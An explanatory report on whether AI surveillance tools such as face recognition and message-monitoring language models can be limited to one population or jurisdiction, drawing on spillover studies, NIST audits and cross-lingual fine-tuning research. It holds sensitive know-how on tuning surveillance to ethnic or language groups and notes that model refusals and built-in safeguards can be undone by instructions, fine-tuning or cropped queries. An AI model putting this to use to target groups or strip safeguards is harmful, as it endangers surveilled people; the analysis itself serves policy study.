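# Can AI Surveillance Capabilities Be Restricted by Target Population or Jurisdiction?

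## What it means to restrict a capability by population or place

AI surveillance is the use of trained software to watch people, for instance by identifying a face in a crowd or selecting a few messages out of millions for an analyst to read. Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and some employers use these tools. A legislature can ban a use for everybody, or it can try a narrower limit based on population or territory, so that the tools work on some people and not on others.

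Suppose an immigration agency wants software that is better at recognising the faces of people from one region, or at reading messages in the language they speak. A lawmaker agrees to fund the tool only if it is useless on everyone else. The agency's request is fairly ordinary. *How AI can enable public surveillance* (Brookings, 2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has confirmed that it uses digital tools to analyse the social media posts of people who apply for visas or green cards. The lawmaker could easily write a rule that forbids the agency to use the tool on anyone else, but her condition is harder to meet because it requires software that would fail if the agency tried.

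Her "everyone else" is also vague, because a restriction can concern the people watched, the user, or the place of use. The surveillance terms in the Pentagon's 2026 contracts with AI companies protect Americans, so they concern the people watched. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concerned the user. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes an export rule that concerns the place of use. Under this rule, exporters need a licence even for software that isn't on any control list if it is for military use in a destination under a United Nations arms embargo.

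Restrictions on who is watched, where the software is used, and who operates it are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest case, when American police watch Americans in America. They differ when French police use the software to watch an American tourist in Marseille. A rule that protects Americans covers her, but a rule about use on American soil does not. Whether a rule about who may operate the software applies depends only on the French police.

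Export law also sorts restrictions by what triggers them. A capability control applies because of what an item can do, usually measured against a list of technical specifications. An end-use control applies because of what someone will do with the item, whether or not the item is listed. An end-user control applies because of who will receive or use it. The lawmaker wants a capability control with a population written into it, but it is not obvious which technical specification would express "cannot recognise citizens".

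### The stages of a surveillance system

Whether such a specification could exist depends on which part of a working system is specific to a population. One example is a face recognition app for American police. An internal DHS document obtained for 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) shows that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, planned the app for local forces in a programme that gives them some immigration powers. At the time, 1,220 agencies belonged to the programme.

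The first stage is collection, as when an officer stops someone and photographs their face with a phone. The camera can photograph anyone, so any selection at this stage comes from the officer's choice of which street to work and whom to stop. For messages, it comes from the choice of which accounts to read or which cable to tap.

Next, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a detector finds the face, the software crops and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, and a neural network converts the pixels into a set of numbers, called a template, for comparison. Two photographs of one person should produce similar templates despite differences in light, pose and age. This stage is general in that one network processes every face, but its accuracy varies by population. With many algorithms, false matches (taking two people for one) are more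 frequent among Africans, African Americans, East Asians and South Asians, while some algorithms developed in China have low rates for East Asians and higher rates for White people. One cause is that the training data include too few faces from some groups, so accuracy can differ between populations even if no one intended it to.

The system then compares the new template with a gallery, the stored set of known faces. The comparison code is usually simple. It measures the distance between two sets of numbers and does not refer to any population. The gallery, however, is a list of people, each with a name or other record attached. The local police app's gallery holds more than 250 million DHS and State Department records. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that Mobile Fortify, the app that federal immigration agents carry, draws on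 databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. An owner can add or remove a whole population by editing the gallery's records, without changing the model.

A narrow gallery limits whom the system can correctly identify. But it protects people outside the gallery less than one might expect because, as the National Academies point out, searches for people who have no entry are the main source of false matches.

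How often that happens depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. The owner sets a single threshold for everyone, though it can produce more false matches in one group than in another. Criminal investigators usually do not use a threshold. Their systems always return the most similar faces in the gallery, even when the person is not in it, and a human reviewer rejects the wrong ones.

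That reviewer, or the officer on the street, makes the last decision. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, lists human adjudicators as a component of many applications, but not all. Where a person does decide, the law can regulate that decision directly. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). But the plaintiff says that under the police department's own policy, matches were already leads only, and that the detective arrested him anyway. Practice may be looser still in immigration enforcement. In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, objected that ICE agents apparently may treat a match as conclusive proof of a person's immigration status despite contrary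 evidence.

A message-reading system is built in much the same way. A language model turns text into numbers, the system compares them with the topics, names or examples its owner has supplied, and an analyst reads the messages that score high enough. The owner's list is also specific to a population here, and the model is mostly general.

### Features and legal status

The lawmaker wants to protect people in a legal category, but the stages that process faces and words cannot detect that category. Citizenship and residence are facts about a person's standing with a state. So is the status of "U.S. person" in American surveillance law, which broadly covers citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations, wherever they are. A model responds to the shape of a face, a language or an accent, and becoming a citizen changes none of these. Under ICE's plan, local officers "do not know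 an individual's citizenship when first encountered", DHS wrote, and the photograph does not show it either. The app can get an answer only by matching the face to a government record and reading the citizenship listed there.

Language, like appearance, can fail to identify a person's nationality. Several governments have had analysts listen to recordings of asylum seekers to judge which country they came from. Nineteen linguists objected in the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004) that nationality and citizenship are political or bureaucratic characteristics with "no necessary connection to language". Speech can sometimes show where a person was socialised, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society, but even that may not identify a single state. Ethnic Armenians speak the same standard variety in Armenia and in Azerbaijan,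 and Hazaras speak Hazaragi on both sides of the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The linguists accepted the method as one piece of evidence among others, and UK Visas and Immigration's *Language analysis* still guides British caseworkers on using it when someone's nationality is in dispute. A model trained on enough recordings may well separate dialects more finely than a human analyst can, but it would still be sorting people by how they talk. Training a model on Hazaragi will also enable it to read messages that American citizens write in Hazaragi, but won't directly help it read messages that Afghans write in English.

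A restriction by legal status therefore has to work through records, so the system must identify people before it can tell whether they are off limits, and any protection for citizens comes only after the scan. ICE conceded that local officers might photograph US citizens with the app. For Mobile Fortify, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a DHS assessment under which agents may collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status" and the government keeps photographs for 15 years, including those that match nothing. Bloomberg News reported that agents have used Mobile Fortify on American protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants.

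The mismatch is a smaller obstacle for a government that wants to single out an ethnic minority. Appearance and language are imperfect signs of ethnicity, but they indicate it far more reliably than they indicate citizenship. They are therefore more useful for targeting an ethnic group than for exempting people with a particular legal status.

### What training changes

The remaining question is whether a developer can improve the model itself for one group alone. A neural network is a long series of calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For face recognition, the examples are photographs labelled by identity, and the network learns to produce similar templates for photographs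 of the same person and different templates for different people. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as photographs of one ethnic group or messages in one dialect. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can often fine-tune it with modest equipment.

An ordinary model does not keep separate weights for each group of people. Fine-tuning it for one group changes weights it also uses for the others, so their results will probably change too, though the size and direction of the change can't be assumed. Face recognition is useful largely because learning carries over to people who were not in the training data. Facebook's researchers made their 2014 breakthrough by training a network on 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 photographs of each, and the industry then adopted the approach for far larger populations. According to the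 National Academies, by 2023 the leading algorithms could search a database of 12 million people's mugshots and return the right entry 99.9 percent of the time, given good photographs. Learning therefore normally carries over between individuals, but how much carries over between groups has to be measured.

Such a measurement must capture capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to make it, even if it normally doesn't. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, contrast this with propensity, which is what a system tends to do. A chatbot that declines to name the person in a photograph may still be able to. The two can vary independently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ. Propensities can also be easy to shift.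 Romero and colleagues describe work in which researchers used only written instructions to move language models up and down a seven-point scale for traits such as risk aversion. A model that normally refuses to analyse citizens' messages would not meet the lawmaker's condition if a different instruction or a little fine-tuning could get it to comply.

A model that is merely bad at recognising a population would not reliably protect the people in it. In a false non-match, the system fails to recognise that two images show the same face, so the person goes unnoticed. In a false match, it links images of two different people, which can lead police to suspect the wrong person. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. According to her complaint, police in North Dakota treated the result as probable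 cause without corroborating it. Low accuracy is particularly dangerous in systems without a similarity threshold, because they return candidates however poor the resemblance.

### The spillover ratio

Take a developer who fine-tunes a model on group A, the target population, and then tests it on group B, which was not in the new data. Dividing the gain on B by the gain on A gives the spillover ratio:

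spillover ratio = gain on group B ÷ gain on group A

Suppose a model must judge whether two photographs show the same person, and half the pairs do, so guessing scores 50 percent. Before fine-tuning aimed at A, the model scores 80 percent on A and 82 percent on B. Afterwards it scores 90 percent on A and 89 percent on B. A has gained 10 points and B has gained 7, so the ratio of B's gain to A's is 0.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that B gained as much as A, so the training had no selective effect. A ratio of 0 would mean that B's score did not change, and a negative ratio would mean that the model became worse on B while it improved on A.

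A ratio of 0 would not be enough for the lawmaker, because it would leave B at 82 percent, where it was before. For the tool to be useless on B, the score would have to drop to 50 percent. That is a loss of 32 points against A's gain of 10, a ratio of −3.2. A low ratio shows that new training can be selective, but it doesn't mean the model has lost any ability it already had.

The ratio can also make an improvement look well contained when B starts with high accuracy. If B had risen from 99 percent to 99.7, its gain would be 0.7 points and the ratio only 0.07, even though the model would have eliminated 70 percent of its errors on B, compared with half of its errors on A (from 20 percent to 10). Measured by the share of errors removed, the ratio would be 1.4, and B would have benefited more than the group the developer was targeting. The ratio is also unreliable when A barely improves, because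 dividing by a very small gain turns chance differences on B into large numbers.

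## Face recognition: what training on one group does for the others

The most direct way to measure how much learning carries over between groups is to train a face recognition model on one group alone and test it on the others. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) did this to study fairness in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They wanted to test whether a training set with equal numbers of people from each group gives the most even results, as many developers assume.

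### Training on one group at a time

The researchers took their training photographs from BUPT-Balancedface, a public collection covering 28,000 celebrities. The celebrities are split evenly into four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, with roughly 300,000 photographs in each. The researchers trained every model from scratch on a single group, using one of four methods (VGGFace2, CenterLoss, SphereFace and ArcFace) that differ in how they score a model's errors during training. They trained five models for each combination of group and method, 80 in all.

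Each model then judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The test collection, Racial Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs for each group. Both faces in a pair come from the same group and half of the pairs show one person, so guessing scores 50 percent. With ArcFace, generally the most accurate of the four methods, the models judged these percentages of pairs correctly:

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
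|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

These models started with no skill, so the gain on each group is the score minus the 50 percent expected from guessing. Models trained on African faces gained 35.5 points on African faces and 32.4 on Caucasian ones, a spillover ratio of 0.91. Their ratio was 0.87 for Indian faces and 0.70 for Asian faces. The lowest ratio, 0.39, was from Asian to African faces: models trained on Asian faces gained 21.8 points on Asian faces but 8.6 on African ones.

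The other three methods gave similar results. For Asian-trained models tested on African faces, the ratio was between 0.37 and 0.45. For African-trained models tested on Caucasian faces, it was at least 0.91. With CenterLoss it slightly exceeded 1, because the models did better on Caucasian faces (74.8 percent) than on the African faces they had trained on (73.7 percent).

Caucasian-trained models scored 76.4 percent on Asian faces, while Asian-trained models scored only 71.8 percent. African-trained models also beat the Asian-trained ones. The pattern held for all four methods, and for Indian faces too. These results suggest that a developer targeting Asian people would have done better to collect photographs of White people. The spillover ratio does not show this, because it compares one model's gains on two groups, not two models' scores on the same group.

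Experiments with mixed training sets supported the same conclusion. Gwilliam and colleagues trained ArcFace models on 89 mixtures of the four groups, each with 5,000 people. The mixture with the highest average accuracy was three-quarters African and one-quarter Caucasian, with no Asian or Indian faces.

### How well the result holds up

One simpler explanation for the poor results from Asian and Indian training data is the size of the faces in the photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that these faces often filled more of the image than faces in the test photographs did. A model trained on close-ups may do badly on smaller faces from any group.

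That difference largely disappeared in a second study. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022) used the same two collections and the ArcFace method, but first cropped and aligned every face to a standard size. Its models were more accurate throughout, and accuracy for each group was highest when the models were trained on that group's faces. Asian-trained models scored 89.2 percent on Asian faces, against 77.7 percent for Caucasian-trained models. The two studies differ in other ways, such as the length of training, but the advantage of Caucasian training data on Asian faces probably came from how Gwilliam and colleagues prepared the photographs.

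The spillover ratios changed much less than the scores. In this table, the first figure in each cell comes from the ArcFace results of Gwilliam and colleagues and the second from those of Kolla and Savadamuthu:

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | – | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| Asian | 0.39 / 0.54 | – | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
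| Caucasian | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.65 | – | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Indian | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.88 | – |

Ten of the twelve pairs of figures lie within about 0.06 of each other. The two exceptions are the lowest ratios in the earlier study, for Asian-trained and Indian-trained models tested on African faces, and both were considerably higher in the later study. The Asian-trained model's score on African faces rose from 58.6 percent to 71.3 percent with no African faces in the training data. The low ratios in the earlier study, which had looked most like a natural boundary between two groups, were therefore partly due to weaknesses in the first set of models.

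Image quality may explain some of what remains. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored every photograph with quality-assessment software and found the highest average for African faces and the lowest for Asian faces. They think this helps explain why models trained on African faces did so well on other groups, though they warn that the software may be biased. They also used their models to measure how similar faces from different groups were. African faces were the least similar to the rest, which fits the low scores on African faces whenever the training data left them out.

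In the closest recent repeat, *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) reversed the design, training one model on all four groups and four more that each left out one group. Accuracy on the omitted group fell from 92.9 to 80.3 percent for African faces, from 93.3 to 84.0 for Asian faces, from 95.7 to 90.9 for Caucasian faces, and from 94.0 to 90.2 for Indian faces. Counting only accuracy above the 50 percent baseline, the models kept between 70 and 91 percent of the all-group model's performance on the group they had not trained on. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) ran the same comparison and got similar figures.

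A ban on training with a protected group's faces would therefore have a real effect, since the error rate on African faces nearly tripled. But the model would still get four out of five difficult pairs right, which is far from meeting the lawmaker's condition that the tool be useless on everyone else.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains that Racial Faces in the Wild uses the hardest different-person pairs within each group, while another common test collection uses random pairs. Scores on Racial Faces in the Wild therefore understate how well a model would separate two strangers picked at random. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up 1.6 percent of the dataset's African group, compared with 26 to 32 percent of the other groups, so the results for African faces are almost entirely results for men.

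The four labels are also crude. Each covers very different people, and the collections assign them regardless of how those people would describe themselves. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people within one label are interchangeable as training data. The researchers trained a classifier to score how typical each face was of its assigned group, then removed half of the African-labelled people from the training set. Accuracy on African faces fell by 0.6 points when they kept the most typical half and by 3.4 points when they kept the least typical half. The score measures only how easily software sorts a face into a category, but the results show that "trained on African faces" can describe quite different models. A real target population, such as one ethnic minority within a country, could also resemble its neighbours much more closely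 than these four groups resemble one another. That would probably mean more spillover, though these experiments do not test it.

### Larger datasets and existing models

Seven thousand people is a small training set by commercial standards. Kolla and Savadamuthu also trained a model on MS1MV3, which covers about 91,000 people; 76 percent of its faces are Caucasian and under 3 percent are Indian. That model scored 97.3 percent on Indian faces, compared with 95.5 percent for a model trained on equal numbers from each group. The result is some evidence that volume matters more than the mix. However, Huber and colleagues point out that the collection from which MS1MV3 derives shares some people with the test set, so the model may have been trained on some of the test faces.

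Training on one sex provides a cleaner check at larger scale. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at two American universities, describes models trained on about 1.9 million photographs of 22,499 people, either all men or all women. At a strict threshold that wrongly matches only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, the male-only model still recognised 94.9 percent of same-person pairs of White women, compared with 97.7 percent for the female-only model. Guessing would score almost nothing at that threshold, so the spillover ratio from White men to White women is about 0.95. However, the male-only model missed more than twice as many of the women's pairs as the female-only model, so the training did have a selective effect. The result for sex may not carry over exactly to ethnicity.

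Training on other groups can also improve recognition of the target group. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiments, adding the other three groups to the training data raised accuracy on Asian faces from 89.2 percent to 94.4, which removed nearly half of the errors. The other groups gained at least as much in proportion. Some of this gain comes from having four times as many photographs, but a developer who wants the best tool for one population still has a good reason to train it on everyone, because a model trained only on that population would be more selective but less accurate.

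A developer might instead build separate parts for separate groups. In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) gave a network extra weights for each group, used only on that group's faces, and a training rule meant to even out performance across groups. The extra weights made up about one percent of the network. Accuracy was higher than an ordinary network's by 1.2 points for East Asian faces, 0.8 for Black faces, 0.3 for South Asian faces and almost nothing for White faces. The researchers were trying to reduce bias, not isolate a capability, but the small gains suggest that most of what a network needs to tell faces apart is common to all four groups.

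All these researchers built new models, whereas an agency would more likely fine-tune an existing one, so it matters how additional photographs of one group affect a model that already handles everyone. Gwilliam and colleagues came closest to testing this. They started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person, then added five photographs per person for one group only. Adding Caucasian photographs improved accuracy on African and Caucasian faces by almost the same amount. Adding Indian photographs improved accuracy on African, Caucasian and Indian faces by very similar amounts. For these pairs of groups the spillover ratio was close to 1, so the extra data had hardly any selective effect. Adding new people instead of new photographs usually improved accuracy less. The models were still trained on all four groups together. Fine-tuning on one group alone could make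 a model lose some of its accuracy on the others, and its effect on face recognition remains an open question here.

### Recognising people after training on objects

A developer might go further and remove people from the training data altogether. Police use instance search to find every appearance of a particular object, such as a car or a bag, in hours of video. A force that wanted to protect privacy might choose an instance search model trained only on objects. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) tested whether such a model could also perform person re-identification, which means picking out the same person in images from different cameras.

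Two training sets had about 93,000 images each. One included 1,792 people among its objects and the other had none. The resulting models were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when all the correct images come at the top of the search results. CLIP, a widely used image model, scored 88.7 on searches for people when fine-tuned on the set with people and 86.8 when fine-tuned on the set without them. Leaving people out lowered the scores of three other models by between 2.5 and 3.4 points.

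CLIP had already learned from captioned web images that included people, so its score does not come from objects alone. The researchers therefore also trained the same network from scratch. It scored 79.7 with people in the training data and 78.4 without, so the ability does not depend on earlier training. On CUHK03, whose low-resolution images are closer to real surveillance footage, the scores were much lower but similarly close, at 20.1 with people and 19.6 without.

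Fine-tuning CLIP on objects alone also improved its searches for people. It scored 68.3 on these searches before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on objects alone added 18.5 points, and fine-tuning on data that included people added 20.4, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came without any people in the new data. The share was similar on CUHK03 and about three-quarters on Market-1501, another surveillance-style collection. Since training on cars and animals improves a model's searches for people this much, training on one group of people probably improves its searches for others at least somewhat.

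This skill differs from face recognition, though, because the models rely heavily on clothes and accessories. On CUHK03 images cropped to upper clothing, CLIP still scored 25.6, compared with 33.8 for the whole person, and it scored 18.5 on bags alone. Performance would drop sharply once people changed their outfits. The models can follow someone through a day's footage, but they cannot name a stranger without other records.

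Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the ability in two ways. Index exclusion uses a separate detector to spot people and keeps them out of the searchable database. Confusion loss changes the training itself, so that the model produces dissimilar templates for images of the same person. They measured the effect on searches for people and for everything else:

| Safeguard | Searches for people | Searches for other objects |
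|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Index exclusion | 4.4 | 89.0 |
| Confusion loss | 10.6 | 82.8 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 |

Combining the safeguards nearly eliminated the ability but lowered the score on ordinary objects by eight points. Index exclusion works outside the model, so an owner who controls the software could switch it off. It also depends on the detector, and the researchers warn that detectors may miss people from some groups more often than others. Confusion loss was easier to get around than the main scores suggest. It cut the score on CUHK03 to 0.6 for whole people, but searching with a cropped part of the body raised it to 6.1. These scores are still low, though better detectors for clothing and bags might raise them. Both methods separate people from objects, a difference that software can detect in an image. The lawmaker would not have this advantage, because software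 cannot tell from an image who is a citizen.

Face recognition models also pick up information about ethnicity. To build the classifier for their study, Neto and colleagues took a trained face recognition model, froze its weights and trained one additional layer to sort faces into the four groups. This worked far better than training a classifier from scratch. A model built only to tell individuals apart therefore already contains much of what is needed to sort people by ethnicity, a function that some Chinese companies have sold as a product.

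### Audits of finished products

These experiments used small research models. For commercial products, the main public evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. NIST does not control the training data, so it can measure differences in accuracy between groups but not how training on one group affects accuracy on others.

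*FRTE Demographics* describes NIST's current method for testing one-to-one comparison, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets a single threshold for each algorithm, at which about 3 in 100,000 such comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the false match rate for each group. To measure false non-matches, it compares airport entry photographs with good portraits of the same people, at a somewhat stricter threshold.

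NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes tests of one-to-many search, in which software looks for a face in a gallery. The tests cover eight groups: women and men from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which the records do not contain. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes places such as France and the United States. The gallery holds about 350,000 people, and NIST searches it with photographs of some people who are in it and some who are not.

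False match rates can differ greatly between groups. In one example from this NIST guide, last updated in December 2025, an algorithm produces false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The size of each group in the gallery affects these figures, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. But the gallery has only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which can hardly account for a 200-fold gap, and it has fewer West African women than Eastern European women.

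A current algorithm may treat groups very differently or fairly evenly, and the buyer has to check which. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), an earlier audit covering 189 algorithms and 18 million photographs, found a similar range. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Yet some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches, so high accuracy on one group does not have to come at the expense of the others.

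The 2019 audit is also the best evidence that a product's origin can favour one population. Grother and colleagues found low false match rates for East Asian faces among some algorithms developed in China. This finding covers only one type of error and not all Chinese algorithms, so it does not support a general claim about Asian developers. Training data are the obvious explanation, but the audit did not investigate the cause. It also gave no sign that the Chinese algorithms failed to work on other populations.

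### Whether poor accuracy protects a group

A face recognition system that works badly on a group can still harm its members, because a false match brings suspicion on the wrong person. Only a false non-match lets someone go unnoticed. Grother and colleagues found that false non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, far less than false match rates did.

In tests on American police mugshots, the algorithms were least likely to miss African American and White people who were in the database (a false non-match), but they were relatively likely to confuse African Americans with someone else (a false match). American Indians had higher false non-match rates than White people, which may have hidden a few of them from a search. But they also had the highest false match rates of any group, so the algorithms were most likely to mistake one American Indian for another.

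The training experiments suggest why inaccuracy takes this form. Kolla and Savadamuthu calculated how similar two faces had to be for each model to match them while keeping false matches to one in a thousand. This threshold was higher for groups missing from the model's training data, which means a model tends to give different people in those groups similar templates. A threshold that suits the groups in the training data will therefore produce too many false matches in the missing ones.

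Large galleries magnify the problem. If *f* is the chance that two different people match and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a search for someone who is not there returns at least one false match is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose the gallery holds 100,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph. With a false match rate of one in ten million, about 1 percent of searches return at least one false match, and with a rate 100 times higher, about 63 percent do. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not simply compare the photograph with each entry in turn, so this calculation does not fit every product.

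If a system raises a false alarm in most searches when scanning crowds, reviewers would soon be overwhelmed, and an agency might stop using it on that group. But the agency can also raise the match threshold, which would reduce false matches and make the system usable again, though it would miss more of the people the agency was looking for. NIST notes that a system normally keeps one threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in each photograph. But an operator who is watching one population, in one district or against one gallery, knows in advance who will mostly appear on camera and can set the threshold to suit them.

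Kolla and Savadamuthu's model trained on Asian faces judged 76.9 percent of all pairs correctly with one threshold for everybody. With a separate threshold for each of the four groups, its average across them was 80.4 percent. This improvement required no new training data, so any protection a group gets from a badly chosen threshold lasts only until someone changes the threshold.

Grother and colleagues point out that police investigations usually work without a threshold, so group differences in false match rates don't affect how many candidates the software returns. The outcome then depends on the human reviewer. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex as well as those of the people in the photographs.

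False matches can lead to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, in front of his family after a face recognition system wrongly matched him with a suspect, as Kolla and Savadamuthu recount. The Tennessee woman who spent months in jail had a similar experience. False matches in shops can also cause harm. NIST cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

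These cases show that a person can be jailed after a system misidentifies them, though the software was not the only cause, since police chose to act on its results. They don't show how often false matches lead to arrests, or whether some groups suffer them more, because nobody knows how many go unreported. A more accurate system might have spared both people, but it would also be better at finding people like them whenever the police wanted to. A legislature that responds to wrongful arrests by requiring equal accuracy for every group is therefore asking for a tool that can identify more people, and it would need separate rules on when police may use that tool.

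## Language models: what fine-tuning in one language does for the others

The face recognition experiments don't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on one group alone. Language model researchers have tested this directly by fine-tuning a model in one language and measuring how its performance changes in others. Their results apply to text surveillance to the extent that a language can stand in for a population.

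### Language as a stand-in for a population

A developer who wants to monitor one population's messages will usually start with its language. Messages don't show the writer's face, and many contain no names, places or topics that hint at who wrote them, but every message is in some language. Software can recognise that language automatically, and developers already sort their training data and tests by language.

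Languages match populations only loosely, as the example of Hazaragi showed, partly because many populations can share a language. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) trained models on six dialects of Arabic, including Moroccan, Tunisian, Najdi (from central Saudi Arabia) and Mesopotamian (mostly from Iraq). A monitoring tool trained on that mixture would work on messages from all these countries, even if the agency cared about only one of them. A tool for a single dialect would still cover the diaspora, such as a family in Detroit writing to relatives in Beirut.

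When a bilingual target switches to English or French, a tool trained on Arabic can follow them only if its new ability carries over to that language. This spillover helps the agency track its targets, but it also makes the tool usable on everyone else who writes in the second language.

### One task and one language at a time

The most systematic measurements come from *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025). The study used nine publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and four multiple-choice tests that exist in the same eleven languages. The tests cover school science (ARC-Challenge), everyday common sense (HellaSwag), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and academic knowledge (Global-MMLU).

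Four tests in eleven languages make 44 combinations. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one combination at a time, using at most 300 questions, then tested it on all 44. They repeated every run three times. They split the questions into training and test sets the same way in every language, so no model was fine-tuned on a translation of a test question.

Fine-tuning in one language raised scores on the same test in other languages by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Scores rose in 66.4 percent of cases and fell by a point or more in 7.1 percent. Fine-tuning in the tested language added about 2 points, so the gain in other languages was about 62 percent of the direct gain.

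That ratio is a rough average. Nearly four-fifths of the cross-language gain came from TruthfulQA, where scores rose by 3.91 points. Scores on the other three tests rose by about 0.4 points on average, with no improvement on HellaSwag. The models trained on the full text of each question and answer for TruthfulQA, but only on the answers for the other tests, which may explain part of TruthfulQA's larger gain.

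The spillover ratio also varied in a smaller experiment with three of the models, two of the tests and three training languages, from about 0.9 to 2.3 depending on how many weights the researchers trained. The other languages often gained more than the training language. However, the direct gains were mostly below one point, too small for a reliable ratio, and including Bengali, which is hard to improve, probably lowered them. These results suggest that other languages usually share in the improvement, but that a regulator could not rely on the ratio staying at 0.62.

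The boundary between languages was also weak when models were tested on tasks they hadn't trained on. Models that trained on one test gained 0.81 points on the other tests in the same language and 0.78 points on those in different languages, so changing the language made little further difference.

### Which languages gain

The gains were uneven. For each language, this table gives the average number of points it gained when models trained in other languages, and the average number that training in it added to the others:

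| Language | Gained from training in others | Added to others |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 1.18 |
| Italian | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| German | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| English | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Portuguese | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Chinese | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Arabic | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Indonesian | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| French | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Hindi | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.97 |

In a statistical breakdown by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the test language accounted for 75 percent of the variation in gains and the training language for only 9 percent. Spanish gained the most from training in each of the other ten languages, including Arabic and Chinese. Bengali gained the least from nine of the ten.

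Spillover between two languages therefore depends on the direction. Training in Bengali raised Spanish scores by 1.46 points, while training in Spanish raised Bengali scores by 0.60. If the citizens the lawmaker wants to exempt mostly write in English, her problem is that training in the target's language can improve a model's English too. English scores rose by 0.71 points after training in Bengali, 0.90 after Hindi and 1.00 after Arabic, and general-purpose models usually handle English well to begin with.

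Fine-tuning a surveillance tool for use on other populations would improve it less in Bengali and Hindi. But this gives speakers of those languages little protection from anyone who decides to train on them, as some Chinese developers have done with minority languages. A developer also couldn't easily predict which languages a particular model will improve in. Broad language groups ranked similarly across the nine models, with Romance languages above Indic ones, but the order of individual languages was hardly consistent at all.

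There is some evidence that fine-tuning in one language helps related languages most. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger between languages with similar grammar. The two largest gains in the study were in Spanish, from fine-tuning in Portuguese and in Italian. But Spanish improves easily from any source, which must explain part of those gains, and Bengali gained more from English than from Hindi, a related language.

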